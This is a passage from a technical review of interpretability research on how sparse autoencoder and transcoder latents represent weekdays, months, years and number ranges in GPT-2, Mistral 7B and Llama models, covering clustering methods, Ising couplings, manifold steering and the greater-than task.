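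Three features of the measurement could also make the dictionaries look further from capturing the manifolds than they are. One is the number of dimensions assumed for each manifold. Bhalla and colleagues treat years as a three-dimensional helix, but the generalized helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to integers uses nine functions. If years are as complicated, a dictionary that needs nine latents for them might still be capturing the manifold.

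Another difficulty is that real activations contain more than the quantity of interest. The researchers developed the score on artificial data, where they knew what each manifold contributed to each vector. Nobody knows this for Llama, so the score presumably has to use the measured activations instead. Activations for the weekday prompts also vary with the time, so latents that reconstruct the time would count towards the number needed for the day.

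The greedy method can also pick latents that point in a useful direction but do not fire, like the GPT-2 latents for politicians that lined up with the years. A similar latent in Llama could take one of the n places without contributing to the reconstruction.

For weekdays, the latents' decoder directions and activations represent the manifold differently. The researchers projected the original activations onto the space spanned by the decoder directions of the top three weekday latents. This reproduced the manifold more faithfully than plotting the three latents' activations or decoding from those latents alone. A few directions can therefore contain most of a curve even when no small set of latents can reconstruct it, because each latent fires on only part of the curve.

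It is hard to say how far any of this applies to years, because Bhalla and colleagues give the averaged curve but no separate figure for years. The average also covers colors, places and political bias, which may behave quite differently.

### Regions around the weekdays

A sweep over weekdays has only seven values, so it cannot show where a Tuesday latent gives way to a Wednesday latent. To fill the gaps, Bhalla and colleagues found the three directions along which the weekday activations vary most, sampled artificial points throughout that three-dimensional space, and ran each point through a dictionary. They colored each point by the latent that fired most strongly and sized it by how well the dictionary reconstructed it, which they used as a rough guide to how likely the model is to produce such a point.

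Different latents dominated around different days. The shapes of their regions depended on the dictionary's design. TopK dictionaries had wedge-like divisions by angle, while standard ones had flat divisions.

This difference follows from the encoders, as *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper defines a latent's receptive field as the set of vectors on which the latent fires. With the plain encoder, this is every x for which wᵢ · x + bᵢ is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU threshold shifts this boundary but leaves it flat.

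In a TopK dictionary, whether a latent fires also depends on its competitors. In the simplest case, with k = 1 and no biases, latent i can fire only where

wᵢ · x > wⱼ · x for every other latent j

Doubling the length of x doubles both sides and leaves the winner unchanged, so only the direction of x matters. The receptive field is therefore a pyramid with its tip at the origin, or a union of such pyramids for larger k. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that standard and JumpReLU dictionaries work best when a flat boundary can separate one concept from the rest, and TopK dictionaries when concepts differ by angle. Weekdays on a circle around the origin are an example of the second case, because they differ only by angle.

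The colors in the weekday plots mark the strongest latent, not every latent that fires. Where two latents are both active, the color changes at the points where

wᵢ · x + bᵢ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

Training sets all four of these weights and biases, so two dictionaries could place the boundary between Tuesday and Wednesday at different points on the same circle and still assign every real weekday correctly. Many of the colored points also lie away from any activation that Llama produces. At those points, the plot shows how the dictionary would respond to an unfamiliar input and gives little information about the model.

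### Steering along the manifold

To test whether the curves for years and weekdays affect what Llama writes, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations along the curves and recorded the model's next-word probabilities. They divided the range of each quantity into five to ten bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and marked five to ten points on the straight line between each pair of neighboring averages. From each point, they subtracted the overall average, then added the result to the layer-19 activation of one prompt from near the middle of the range.

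The prompts ended in a phrase that called for a word describing the quantity. For example, the researchers tracked the probabilities of seven words, from "freezing" to "burning", after a temperature and "which is". They tracked "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly" after an age and "They are". They report that the probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path, but give no numerical measure of this.

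The test for years is harder to interpret. The researchers asked the model which year it was and tracked the tokens "17", "18", "19", "20" and "21". These look like the first two digits of a year, but Llama 3 would normally begin 1987 with the token "198", so a change in the probability of "19" may not show which year the model would have named.

Several of the same researchers ran a more detailed test on the same model in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's answer probabilities.

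They then moved the activation from one answer to another, both along the curve and in a straight line. Along the curve, probability passed through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it often jumped between answers that were not neighbors. The deviation scores below measure how far the model's outputs differed from those it gives without intervention, so lower is better. For each pair of answers, the correlations compare the distance between their activations with the distance between their outputs along the second curve.

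| Quantity | Correlation, activation distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line activation distance | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, straight-line steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve lowered the deviation by a factor of 2.8. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the reverse test, searching for activations that would make the model's outputs follow their natural sequence. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. These results are evidence that the curves are not just a by-product of how researchers plot activations.

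If ages lay on a straight line, distance along the curve would equal straight-line distance, and the two correlations for ages would be the same. They are 0.999 and 0.36, so the curve must bend a great deal. The "line" in the classification by Bhalla and colleagues is therefore probably best read as a curve with two ends. On such a curve, even a plain encoder could have a latent that activates for people in their forties but not for younger or older people. However, the evidence for bending comes from arithmetic questions at layer 28, and ages might lie straighter in a plain statement at layer 19.

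Neither steering experiment tests individual latents, because both change the activation in many directions at once. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle around the origin, and a latent's decoder direction points from the center towards Wednesday. Raising that latent's activation on a Wednesday prompt pushes the vector outwards, off the circle, and leaves the day unchanged. Moving along the circle to Thursday would require lowering the Wednesday latent while raising the Thursday one. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents often works poorly, but they did not test single-latent steering on years or any other quantity.

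## Grouping latents without knowing the quantity in advance

A prompt sweep can only find latents for a quantity that someone has thought to vary. To find tilings for other quantities, a researcher has to start from the dictionary and group its latents. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, group latents whose decoder directions are similar. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire, and report that grouping by decoder direction did not recover the groups they were looking for. If that failure is general, it casts doubt on the year group that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2.

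### Clustering decoder directions

Two latents can capture a circle of weekdays, but both would then fire on nearly every weekday token, and training penalises that. Engels and colleagues argue that a large dictionary will instead learn many latents in the circle's plane, so that only some of them need to fire on each token. When many directions share a plane, some must be close together, so an algorithm that joins similar directions should group them all.

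Linking latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity can group a whole circle of latents, even though those on opposite sides point in nearly opposite directions. If the decoder directions for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 for neighboring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Linking every pair above 0.5 joins Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, until all seven are connected. With five evenly spaced directions, neighbors have a similarity of only 0.31, so no pair is linked. The method should therefore find circles divided among many latents more easily than circles divided among few, unless the latents also share a common component, which raises all the similarities.

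Engels and colleagues divided the 24,576 latents in the public dictionary for GPT-2's layer 7 into 1,000 clusters, averaging about 25 latents each. They used spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a network of similarities into tightly linked groups. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own dictionaries of 65,536 latents at three layers. Spectral clustering was difficult at that size, so they linked each latent to the two with the most similar directions, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. At layer 8, this gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents.

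They then ran ordinary text through the model and rebuilt each activation using only the latents in one cluster. They skipped tokens on which none of those latents fired and plotted the principal components of the remaining reconstructions. On artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both circles almost exactly.

### Scoring the clusters

Most clusters do not look like anything recognizable, so Engels and colleagues devised two scores to pick out the promising ones. They call a representation reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. Each score measures one of these two kinds of reducibility in a cloud of points.

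The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where a and b are the coordinates of the points after a rotation, and the minimum is over all rotations. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. On a circle, one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, whichever way the axes point, so S is high. In a round Gaussian cloud, one coordinate reveals nothing about the other, and S is zero.

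The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

with the maximum over all vectors v and constants c. In two dimensions, v · f + c = 0 is a line. The index is the largest share of points that any narrow band around a line can contain, where ε = 0.1 makes the band's half-width a tenth of the typical distance from the line. A large share suggests that the cloud consists of separate pieces, one of which lies along the band.

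Engels and colleagues calculated both indices on planes of neighboring principal components (the first and second, the second and third, and so on up to the fifth) and averaged each index across the planes. In the plane where the weekday cluster looks most circular, S is 0.95 bits and M is 0.475. An artificial example that they regard as irreducible had an S of 2.68 bits and an M of 0.18, so the weekday cluster is a much less clear case. When they ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by (1 − M) × S, weekdays came 9th, twentieth-century years 15th and months 28th. Combining the indices differently put months 105th. The scores can narrow a search, but the researchers first picked out these three clusters by eye.

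Calculating the indices on planes also makes a clean tiling look less like a mixture. Suppose seven latents with independent directions fire one at a time. In the full space, some vector v is perpendicular to six of the directions, so v · f is zero whenever any of those six latents fires, and M is about 6/7, or 0.86. By Engels and colleagues' definition, this cluster is a mixture of seven separate parts. In a plane, v can be perpendicular to only one of seven distinct directions, so M is much lower and cannot distinguish a continuous circle from seven separate points arranged in order.

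### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

In GPT-2, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. Weekdays and months look most circular in the second and third principal components, and years in the third and fourth. The first component mostly reflects how strongly the cluster of latents fires. Firing strength also sets the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

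The weekday points gather at the corners of a heptagon and the month points at the corners of a dodecagon, with none in between. A clean tiling would produce this pattern. If only one latent in the cluster fires on Tuesdays, every reconstructed Tuesday lies on a single ray along that latent's decoder direction. The plot then mainly shows how the decoder directions are arranged, and it cannot show whether the model represents anything between Tuesday and Wednesday.

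The evidence is better for weekdays in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues fed the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and at layer 30 the activations moved from Monday's position towards Sunday's and Tuesday's. They also tested whether the model uses the circle to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 right. At layer 8, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle, then subtracted the new answer's score from the old answer's, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher. The result was −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the activations and −2.01 with the plane that clustering had found. At layer 6, the circle fitted at layer 8 no longer worked (0.03), but the plane from clustering still gave −2.32. So clustering found a plane that Mistral uses for this task.

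The year circle has no such support. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, too few to run the same test on its weekday and month circles, and Engels and colleagues did not devise a test for the year circle. The year circle may correspond to part of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to integers, which includes a cycle with a period of 100. In that case, the twentieth century would be one full turn, with 1999 next to 1900 and 1850 close to 1950. But the year circle could also be an open arc, which PCA produces for almost any ordered family. Engels and colleagues did not test whether the two ends meet.

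Mistral's dictionary produced circles for weekdays and months but no recognizable cluster for years. This is weak evidence that Mistral has no year circle, because the researchers clustered only layer 8, used a different algorithm from the one for GPT-2, and inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters. Mistral's tokenizer splits years into digits, which may also have contributed to the missing cluster. Years might also need a similarity threshold other than 0.5. When the researchers varied the threshold, a low value merged the weekday latents into one enormous cluster and a high value split them up.

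Mistral's circles also include words that cover more than one value. "Weekend" tokens fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" tokens between December and January. However, the position of "winter" does not show that any latent fires on December, January and February.

*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, a blog post, describes an automated search that missed even the GPT-2 circles. The search divided a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters and scored each for ring-shaped holes, but no cluster was about weekdays, months or years. The author suspects that the sample of one million tokens was too small or that the ready-made dictionary was unsuitable. The dictionary probably isn't the cause, since Engels and colleagues found the circles using a ready-made one for GPT-2. The sample size may not fully explain the failure either, because a latent that fires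 on 0.022% of tokens, like the one for the 1950s in GPT-2's layer 7, would fire about 220 times in a million.

### The latents behind the year circle

Engels and colleagues do not report how many latents the year cluster contains or which years each one fires on. The cluster must contain at least four latents, because points rebuilt from n latents occupy at most n dimensions and the plot uses the fourth principal component. A separate latent for every year of the century would require 100 latents, four times the average cluster size. This is slight evidence that the latents cover ranges of years, though clusters may vary a lot in size.

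The same dictionary has some latents with wide labels and others with narrow ones. Besides the one for the 1950s, Neuronpedia shows one labeled "years in the late 2000s, particularly 2008" and another that two different models both labeled "references to the year 2011". This fits the pattern in the GPT-2 calendar catalogue, but Neuronpedia does not show whether any of these latents belongs to the year cluster.

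The shape of the plot doesn't show whether the latents respond to ranges of years or to single years. If ten decade latents divided the century with no overlap, all the years would fall on ten rays, and 1961 and 1968 could differ only in their distance from the center. A smooth progression from year to year would require overlapping ranges or many single-year latents. The dictionary and clustering code are public, so anyone could list the latents in the cluster and measure a tuning curve for each. The years from 1930 to 1999 would be easiest to start with because each is a single token in GPT-2.

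### Couplings between latents

Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder directions are the wrong place to look. Latents that capture a manifold may be almost perpendicular, and latents that tile it need not point in similar directions. Instead, they reduce each latent to on or off, with sᵢ = +1 if latent i fires on a token and −1 if it does not. They then fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

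p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum is over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if, given the states of all other latents, i and j fire together more often than chance, negative if they do so less often, and zero if they are independent.

Fitting the model amounts to predicting each latent from the rest:

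P(sᵢ = +1 | the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ)))

A penalty on the couplings keeps them from growing without limit when two latents never fire together. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million couplings to estimate. Bhalla and colleagues then ignore the signs of the couplings and look for groups of strongly coupled latents. Finally, they check that the activations within a group vary in only a few directions.

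An invented example shows the reason for using couplings instead of correlations. Suppose latent A fires mainly on the 1950s, B mainly on the 1960s, and C on years in general. In a sample of about a million tokens, the counts are as follows.

| | A and B fire | Only A fires | Only B fires | Neither fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C fires | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| C is silent | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |

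A and B each fire on 13,001 tokens, so chance alone would make them coincide on about 163. They coincide on 1,001, which is a positive correlation. The reason is that both fire mostly on years, and years are rare. To remove this effect, the coupling compares counts within a single row:

J(A, B) = ¼ ln[(both × neither) / (only A × only B)]

The top and bottom rows both give ¼ ln(1/9), or −0.55. The couplings of A and B with C are both +1.45. So on tokens that are years, A and B tend not to activate together, as should be the case for latents that divide a manifold.

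The negative coupling between A and B suggests a shared manifold largely because the dictionary also contains the general year latent C. A latent for the word "cat" would also never fire on the same token as A, but C could account for most of that in the model, since it fires with A and not with "cat". Without a general year latent, the coupling between A and "cat" might be just as negative as the one between A and B, so a negative coupling would not show that two latents share a manifold.

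### From couplings to capture, tiling or dilution

To classify a group of n latents, Bhalla and colleagues average the signs of its couplings:

ρ = (number of positive pairs − number of negative pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In a small group, a ρ near +1 indicates capture. In a group with many more latents than the manifold has dimensions, a ρ near −1 indicates a clean tiling and one near zero indicates dilution. They report mixed signs in Llama 3.1 8B as part of their case that its dictionaries dilute manifolds, but they give no value of ρ for years.

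A few general latents can make a clean tiling look like dilution. The largest dictionary in the GPT-2 calendar catalogue has seven latents for single days and three for all days. If the single-day latents exclude one another and every other pair is positively coupled, the group has 21 negative pairs and 24 positive ones, so ρ = 3/45, or about 0.07, even though seven of the ten latents divide the week perfectly.

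Weak activations shift the result in the same direction. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so a 1960s latent that responds faintly to the 1950s and 1970s would overlap with both of its neighbors. Counting only activations above, say, a tenth of each latent's maximum would show how much of the apparent dilution comes from these weak activations.

Rare latents are harder to group. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 0.022% of tokens, the rate Neuronpedia gives for the 1950s latent, would fire on the same token about once in 21 million tokens. If two latents this rare never fire together in a sample of a few million tokens, that is almost no evidence that they fire together less often than chance would predict. A general year latent helps only if the sample contains enough years.

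### The comparison with cosine similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of how closely two latents are related. They took three latents each for colors, weekdays and temperature, and checked whether each measure gave high values within a quantity and low values between quantities. Couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent fires given that the other does) did best. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths both failed.

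This is a problem for judging a single pair of latents by their directions. It is much weaker evidence against clustering a whole dictionary, which can rely on the latents in between. For example, the Monday, Wednesday and Friday latents from the evenly spaced circle of seven have similarities of −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90. On their own they look unrelated, but all seven latents would form one cluster at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers' greedy method for choosing latents may have made the problem worse, because it favors directions unlike those already chosen.

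Conditional co-activation succeeded, which suggests that the latents in the test overlapped. In a clean tiling, latents for the same quantity would never fire together, and conditional co-activation would be close to zero within quantities as well as between them. The test therefore shows little about how well any of the measures works on a clean tiling. The test also did not include years.

Years are also missing from the quantities that Bhalla and colleagues name from their search of a whole dictionary. Using couplings on a BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents, they recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. That group is good evidence that couplings can reveal something new. Still, Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping latents after training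 as an unreliable workaround until better dictionaries exist.

Engels, Liao and colleagues partly anticipated this disagreement in an earlier version of the clustering paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They proposed clustering latents by either cosine similarity or Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They reasoned that two latents spanning a circle would have high Jaccard similarity, while a larger set would have lower Jaccard similarity but more similar directions. In the 2025 version, they cluster by cosine similarity alone and suggest combining the two measures in future work.

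The table gives the three measures for some simple cases in which the directions are evenly spaced around a circle. The cosine threshold is 0.5.

| Latents | Cosine similarity | Jaccard similarity | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that capture a circle | misses them | groups them | group them |
| Seven that each fire on one weekday | groups them | misses them | group them, given a general weekday latent and enough text |
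| Four that each fire on a quarter of a circle | misses them | misses them | group them, under the same conditions |
| A year latent and a politician latent with a similar direction | groups them wrongly | keeps them apart | probably keep them apart |

The third row is the most worrying for range-tuned latents. If a dictionary divided the twentieth century into a few wide ranges, a search by cosine similarity might miss those latents entirely, and the result would look the same as Mistral's missing year cluster.

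Dooms and Gauderis (2025) rely less on grouping in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. Their latents respond to products of pairs of coordinates, so combinations of them can describe curved shapes directly. They found an off-center circle for the first digits in a year using only the trained weights. For standard dictionaries, the most direct way to settle the disagreement over years would be to fit couplings to GPT-2's layer-7 dictionary and check whether they pick out the same latents as the year cluster.

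## Number bands in studies of how GPT-2 compares years

A tuning curve does not show what the model uses a number or year for. To find out, some researchers give GPT-2 small a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" and trace how it produces a later year. GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so a sensible next token is a two-digit number above 32. Some of the latents that contribute to the answer fire only if the starting number is in a certain band, such as 6 to 14.

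Hanna and colleagues introduced this greater-than task in 2023, using 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". They scored GPT-2 by the total probability it gave to numbers above the start year, minus the total it gave to the start year and below. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. Probabilities dropped 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars and pilgrimages in the training text rarely lasted longer.

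### Why one neuron is not enough

Hanna and colleagues found that attention heads carry the start year to the last token, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. For each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10, they then replaced the neuron's direct contribution to the answer with its contribution when the start year ends in 01. For most neurons, this made almost no difference. The most important neurons promoted some numbers and suppressed others. None of them compared two numbers by itself, but the sum of the top ten neurons' contributions roughly approximated greater-than.

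A single neuron cannot do better, because it always promotes the same outputs and its activation only sets how strongly. Transcoder latents have the same limit. Write aᵢ(y) for the activation of latent i when the start year is y, and pᵢ(z) for the amount that one unit of activation adds to the score of output z. Leaving aside the final rescaling of the vector, all the latents together add

Σᵢ aᵢ(y) pᵢ(z)

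to the score of z. If every latent fired equally on all start years, this sum would be the same for 1711 and 1790. The model therefore needs several latents that respond differently to different start years.

GPT-2 could compare years using range-tuned latents. Suppose five latents each cover 20 start years and promote every number from the bottom of their range upwards. For 1745, the latent for 40 to 59 fires and promotes 40 to 99. Threshold latents would work just as well. A latent that fires from 20 upwards and one that fires from 40 upwards would both respond to 1745, and if each suppresses the numbers below its threshold, 40 to 99 again score highest. Both schemes wrongly allow 40 to 45. So neither GPT-2's success at the task nor a latent that promotes later years is evidence of range tuning. To tell the two schemes apart, researchers have to check where the latent stops firing.

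The vectors that enter these layers are at least suitable for range tuning, since they lie along a curve in order of start year in a two-dimensional PCA plot. However, removing those two dimensions hardly changed GPT-2's performance, so these layers may rely on something else.

Any bands in this task probably concern two-digit numbers in general, not calendar years. Hanna and colleagues disabled all of GPT-2 except the parts they had identified, and the model still recovered 88.9% of its performance on prices that range "from $17YY to $17". The same parts also make GPT-2 predict a larger number for the end year when an event starts in a year BC, although the number should be smaller.

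### A few latents in layer 10

Dunefsky and colleagues returned to the task in 2024 with a transcoder for GPT-2's layer 10. They ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the latents by how much their activations varied. For the top three, they calculated two scores for every two-digit number.

The de-embedding score estimates how strongly a number excites a latent, using only the weights. If e_y is the model's starting vector for token y and wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction, the direct effect of the token is

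wᵢ · e_y

In this task the start year is on an earlier token, so it can reach the latent only through attention. Dunefsky and colleagues traced most of the start year's effect to one attention head in layer 9. The score for these latents is presumably wᵢ · (M e_y), where M is the matrix the head applies to the vectors it moves.

Direct logit attribution covers the other end of the process. It gives the amount that the latent adds to the score of each possible answer:

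pᵢ(z) = dᵢ · u_z

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction and u_z is the vector that GPT-2 uses to score z as the next token.

Each of the three latents had outputs that made sense for the start years with its highest de-embedding scores, promoting the numbers after those years and suppressing the numbers before them. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that layer 10 may work, at least approximately, through a small set of latents that fire on certain ranges of years and promote the years that follow.

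This is good evidence that the latents' inputs and outputs fit together, but weaker evidence about where each range ends. A de-embedding score leaves out the latent's bias, how strongly the head attends to the start year, and contributions from other layers. All of these affect how high the score must be before the latent fires, so the score may locate the middle of a band quite well but its edges badly. The researchers must have measured real activations on all 100 prompts to rank the latents, but they plot the scores instead.

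They also tested how many latents the task needs. They kept only the k highest-ranked latents, set the rest to zero, and measured GPT-2's performance for each k from 1 to 100. They then compared this with doing the same to layer 10's neurons. Latents did better than neurons when k was below 24. A handful of latents recovered most of the original performance, though even the full transcoder did not match the real MLP.

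Performance dropped sharply when the 24th latent came in. This latent promotes all two-digit numbers about equally, and Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the harm. An exactly equal boost could not do it alone, however. Let V, I and O be the total weights (the exponentials of the scores) of the valid numbers, the invalid numbers and all other tokens. The performance measure is then

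(V − I) / (V + I + O)

Multiplying V and I by the same factor above 1 makes O matter less, so a positive result rises. The damage must therefore come from an uneven boost, or from the latent's effects on layer 11 and on the final rescaling.

Latents and neurons may also differ less than they appear to. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many latents were near-copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that both closely matched the neuron's. In later layers, these copies often account for about half of all activations. The study did not include GPT-2, but layer 10 is GPT-2's second-to-last layer, so some of the latents reported in 2024 could be near-copies of neurons reported in 2023. Comparing their directions would show whether they are.

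Dunefsky and colleagues also came across a band of calendar years while trying to work out the meaning of a randomly chosen layer-8 latent without reading any text. One of its inputs was a layer-0 latent whose highest de-embedding scores included 1966, 1967, 1971 and 1973. The layer-8 latent turned out to fire on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and in this example the layer-0 latent fired on 1969. So a latent that seems to cover the years around 1970 helps GPT-2 recognize a citation, even though citations can contain any year. Latents for other periods presumably do the same for other citations, but the researchers had no reason to look for them.

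### Latents that respond to 1711

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeats the task with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The transcoder has 49,152 latents for each of GPT-2's twelve layers, 589,824 in all, and an average of 79 are active per token.

The researchers traced a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 latents that contributed most. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and drew a heatmap for each latent, with start years as rows and possible answers as columns. They also collected the passages of ordinary text on which each latent fired most strongly. These are some of the latents they picked out by hand.

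| Latent | Start years | Answers it promotes | Where it fires most strongly in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | above 10, up to about 30 | before larger numbers in a sequence |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 | before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | under 27 | small numbers | before numbers under 31 |
| 425104 | no clear pattern | above 12, especially above 60 | before later years in passages full of dates |
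| 399423 | odd numbers | even numbers | before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" |
| 475549 | mostly numbers ending in 1 | numbers ending in 2 | before a 2 |
| 456115 | not specified | multiples of 5 | mainly on punctuation near a 5 |

Latent 461858 is the best candidate for range tuning, since it does not fire below 6 or above 14. The answers it promotes stop about 16 to 24 years after the start year. This roughly fits the drop in probability that Hanna and colleagues saw after 15 to 20 years, so the upper limit of 30 on these answers may reflect how long wars last. Latent 402486 could be a threshold latent that fires below a certain value instead of above it. It promotes small numbers even when the start year is 26, which works against the task. Yet it ranked 14th of 137 latents by influence, so a latent can have a large effect on the answer without making it more accurate.

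The heatmaps link a latent's band to a computation, which an ordinary tuning curve does not. Latent 461858 fires on a limited range of start years and raises the scores of answers that mostly come after them. Goodfire inferred this link by adding up contributions, and did not switch off individual latents to see whether the final answer changed.

The heatmaps show little about how much of the number range the latents cover. A latent that does not fire on 1711 contributes nothing to that prompt, so this method cannot select it, and every band in the table therefore includes 11. If the dictionary also had latents for 30 to 45 and 60 to 80, they would not appear. Goodfire suspects that other start years would reveal many similar latents, each with its own narrow range. Finding them should take little extra work, because the heatmap prompts already cover the other start years. Saving the activations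 of every latent on those prompts would give a tuning curve for each one. Neither this study nor the 2024 one maps a complete set of these latents.

How researchers select latents also affects which widths they find. A latent for 11 alone can rank highly if the only prompt is 1711, but it would rank low by variance, the measure used in the 2024 study. Suppose a latent fires with strength a on a share s of the prompts and doesn't fire on the rest. Its variance is a²s(1 − s), which is 0.25a² if it covers 50 of 100 start years, 0.09a² if it covers ten, and about 0.01a² if it covers one. The single-year latent would have to fire five times as strongly as the 50-year one to rank equally. The two methods would probably find bands of different widths even in the same dictionary.

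Retraining might also change the bands. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 256,000 latents, only about 8% of the latents had a close match in the other transcoder, and most of those were near-copies of neurons. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the model's real computation. Nobody seems to have run either check on Goodfire's dictionary.

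### Why heatmaps and examples disagree

Several latents behave differently in the heatmap than in ordinary text. Latent 349410 responds only to 1711 in the heatmap, but in ordinary text it fires before various numbers under 30, including parts of dates and timestamps. Latent 425104 seems to compare dates in ordinary text, firing before the later ones, but in the heatmap it favors answers above 60 almost regardless of the start year.

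Goodfire's tentative explanation is that a heatmap shows one latent in isolation, whereas the passages show how it behaves within the whole model. Goodfire also warns that this way of measuring a latent's effect on the answer may not suit cross-layer transcoders.

The heatmap formula explains much of the mismatch for latent 425104. Each cell is aᵢ(y)pᵢ(z), so every row is the same list of numbers multiplied by a different activation. If the latent promotes 62 after 1711, it must also promote 62 after 1790, as long as it fires there. A heatmap for one latent therefore can't show answers that shift with the start year. Any comparison has to come from when the latent fires. In a list of dates, it may fire only where a late date is due.

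Isolation cannot explain the blank rows for latent 349410, because its activation is zero on those prompts and Goodfire measured activations with GPT-2's original MLP outputs in place. The blank rows more likely result from the heatmap's use of a single sentence template, like the year sweep in Llama. If the latent responds to many different signs that a small number is coming, this sentence may barely activate it at 11 and fall just short of activating it at all other values. The latent could respond to a much wider range of numbers in a timestamp.

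The passages also suggest that some of these bands concern the next number rather than the one GPT-2 has just read. The latents in the heatmaps fire on the last token of the prompt, before the answer, whereas the calendar latents in earlier catalogues mostly fire on a date itself. Latents 349410 and 402486 fire before numbers up to about 30. The examples for latent 349410 include dates, so that limit may come from the number of days in a month, although Goodfire does not make this connection.

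### Bands and cycles in addition

Goodfire notes that its latents resemble those that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, uses to add two-digit numbers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One latent fires when the model adds a number near 36 to a number near 60, and it helps activate another for sums near 92. Separate latents compute the sum's last digit, 5, which combines with the approximate sum to give 95. When the researchers suppressed latents for the approximate size of the numbers, they disrupted the approximate sum but left the last-digit latents largely unaffected. They plotted each latent over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which shows the full extent of a band within that range.

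Approximate pairs may be a necessary step in addition. Suppose the two numbers a and b reach a latent separately, so that its input before the cut-off at zero is f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c, where g and h are any functions and c is a constant. Then

f(30, 60) + f(60, 30) = f(30, 30) + f(60, 60)

The latent adds a contribution from each number and fires when the total is above zero. If it fires on both 30 + 60 and 60 + 30, those two totals add up to more than zero. The totals for 30 + 30 and 60 + 60 add up to the same amount, so the latent must also fire on at least one of them and cannot respond only to sums near 90. The model first has to recognize particular combinations of numbers, and a later layer can then group those with similar sums. The same limit applies to any neuron that adds up its inputs and cuts off at zero, so this reason for bands does not depend on the dictionary. The limit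 does not determine how wide the bands are.

In open models, the clearest evidence on addition is for responses to numbers that repeat at regular intervals. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht and colleagues trace addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. When they switched off all the others in the layer, accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds to the last digit, so it fires on many separate stretches of numbers.

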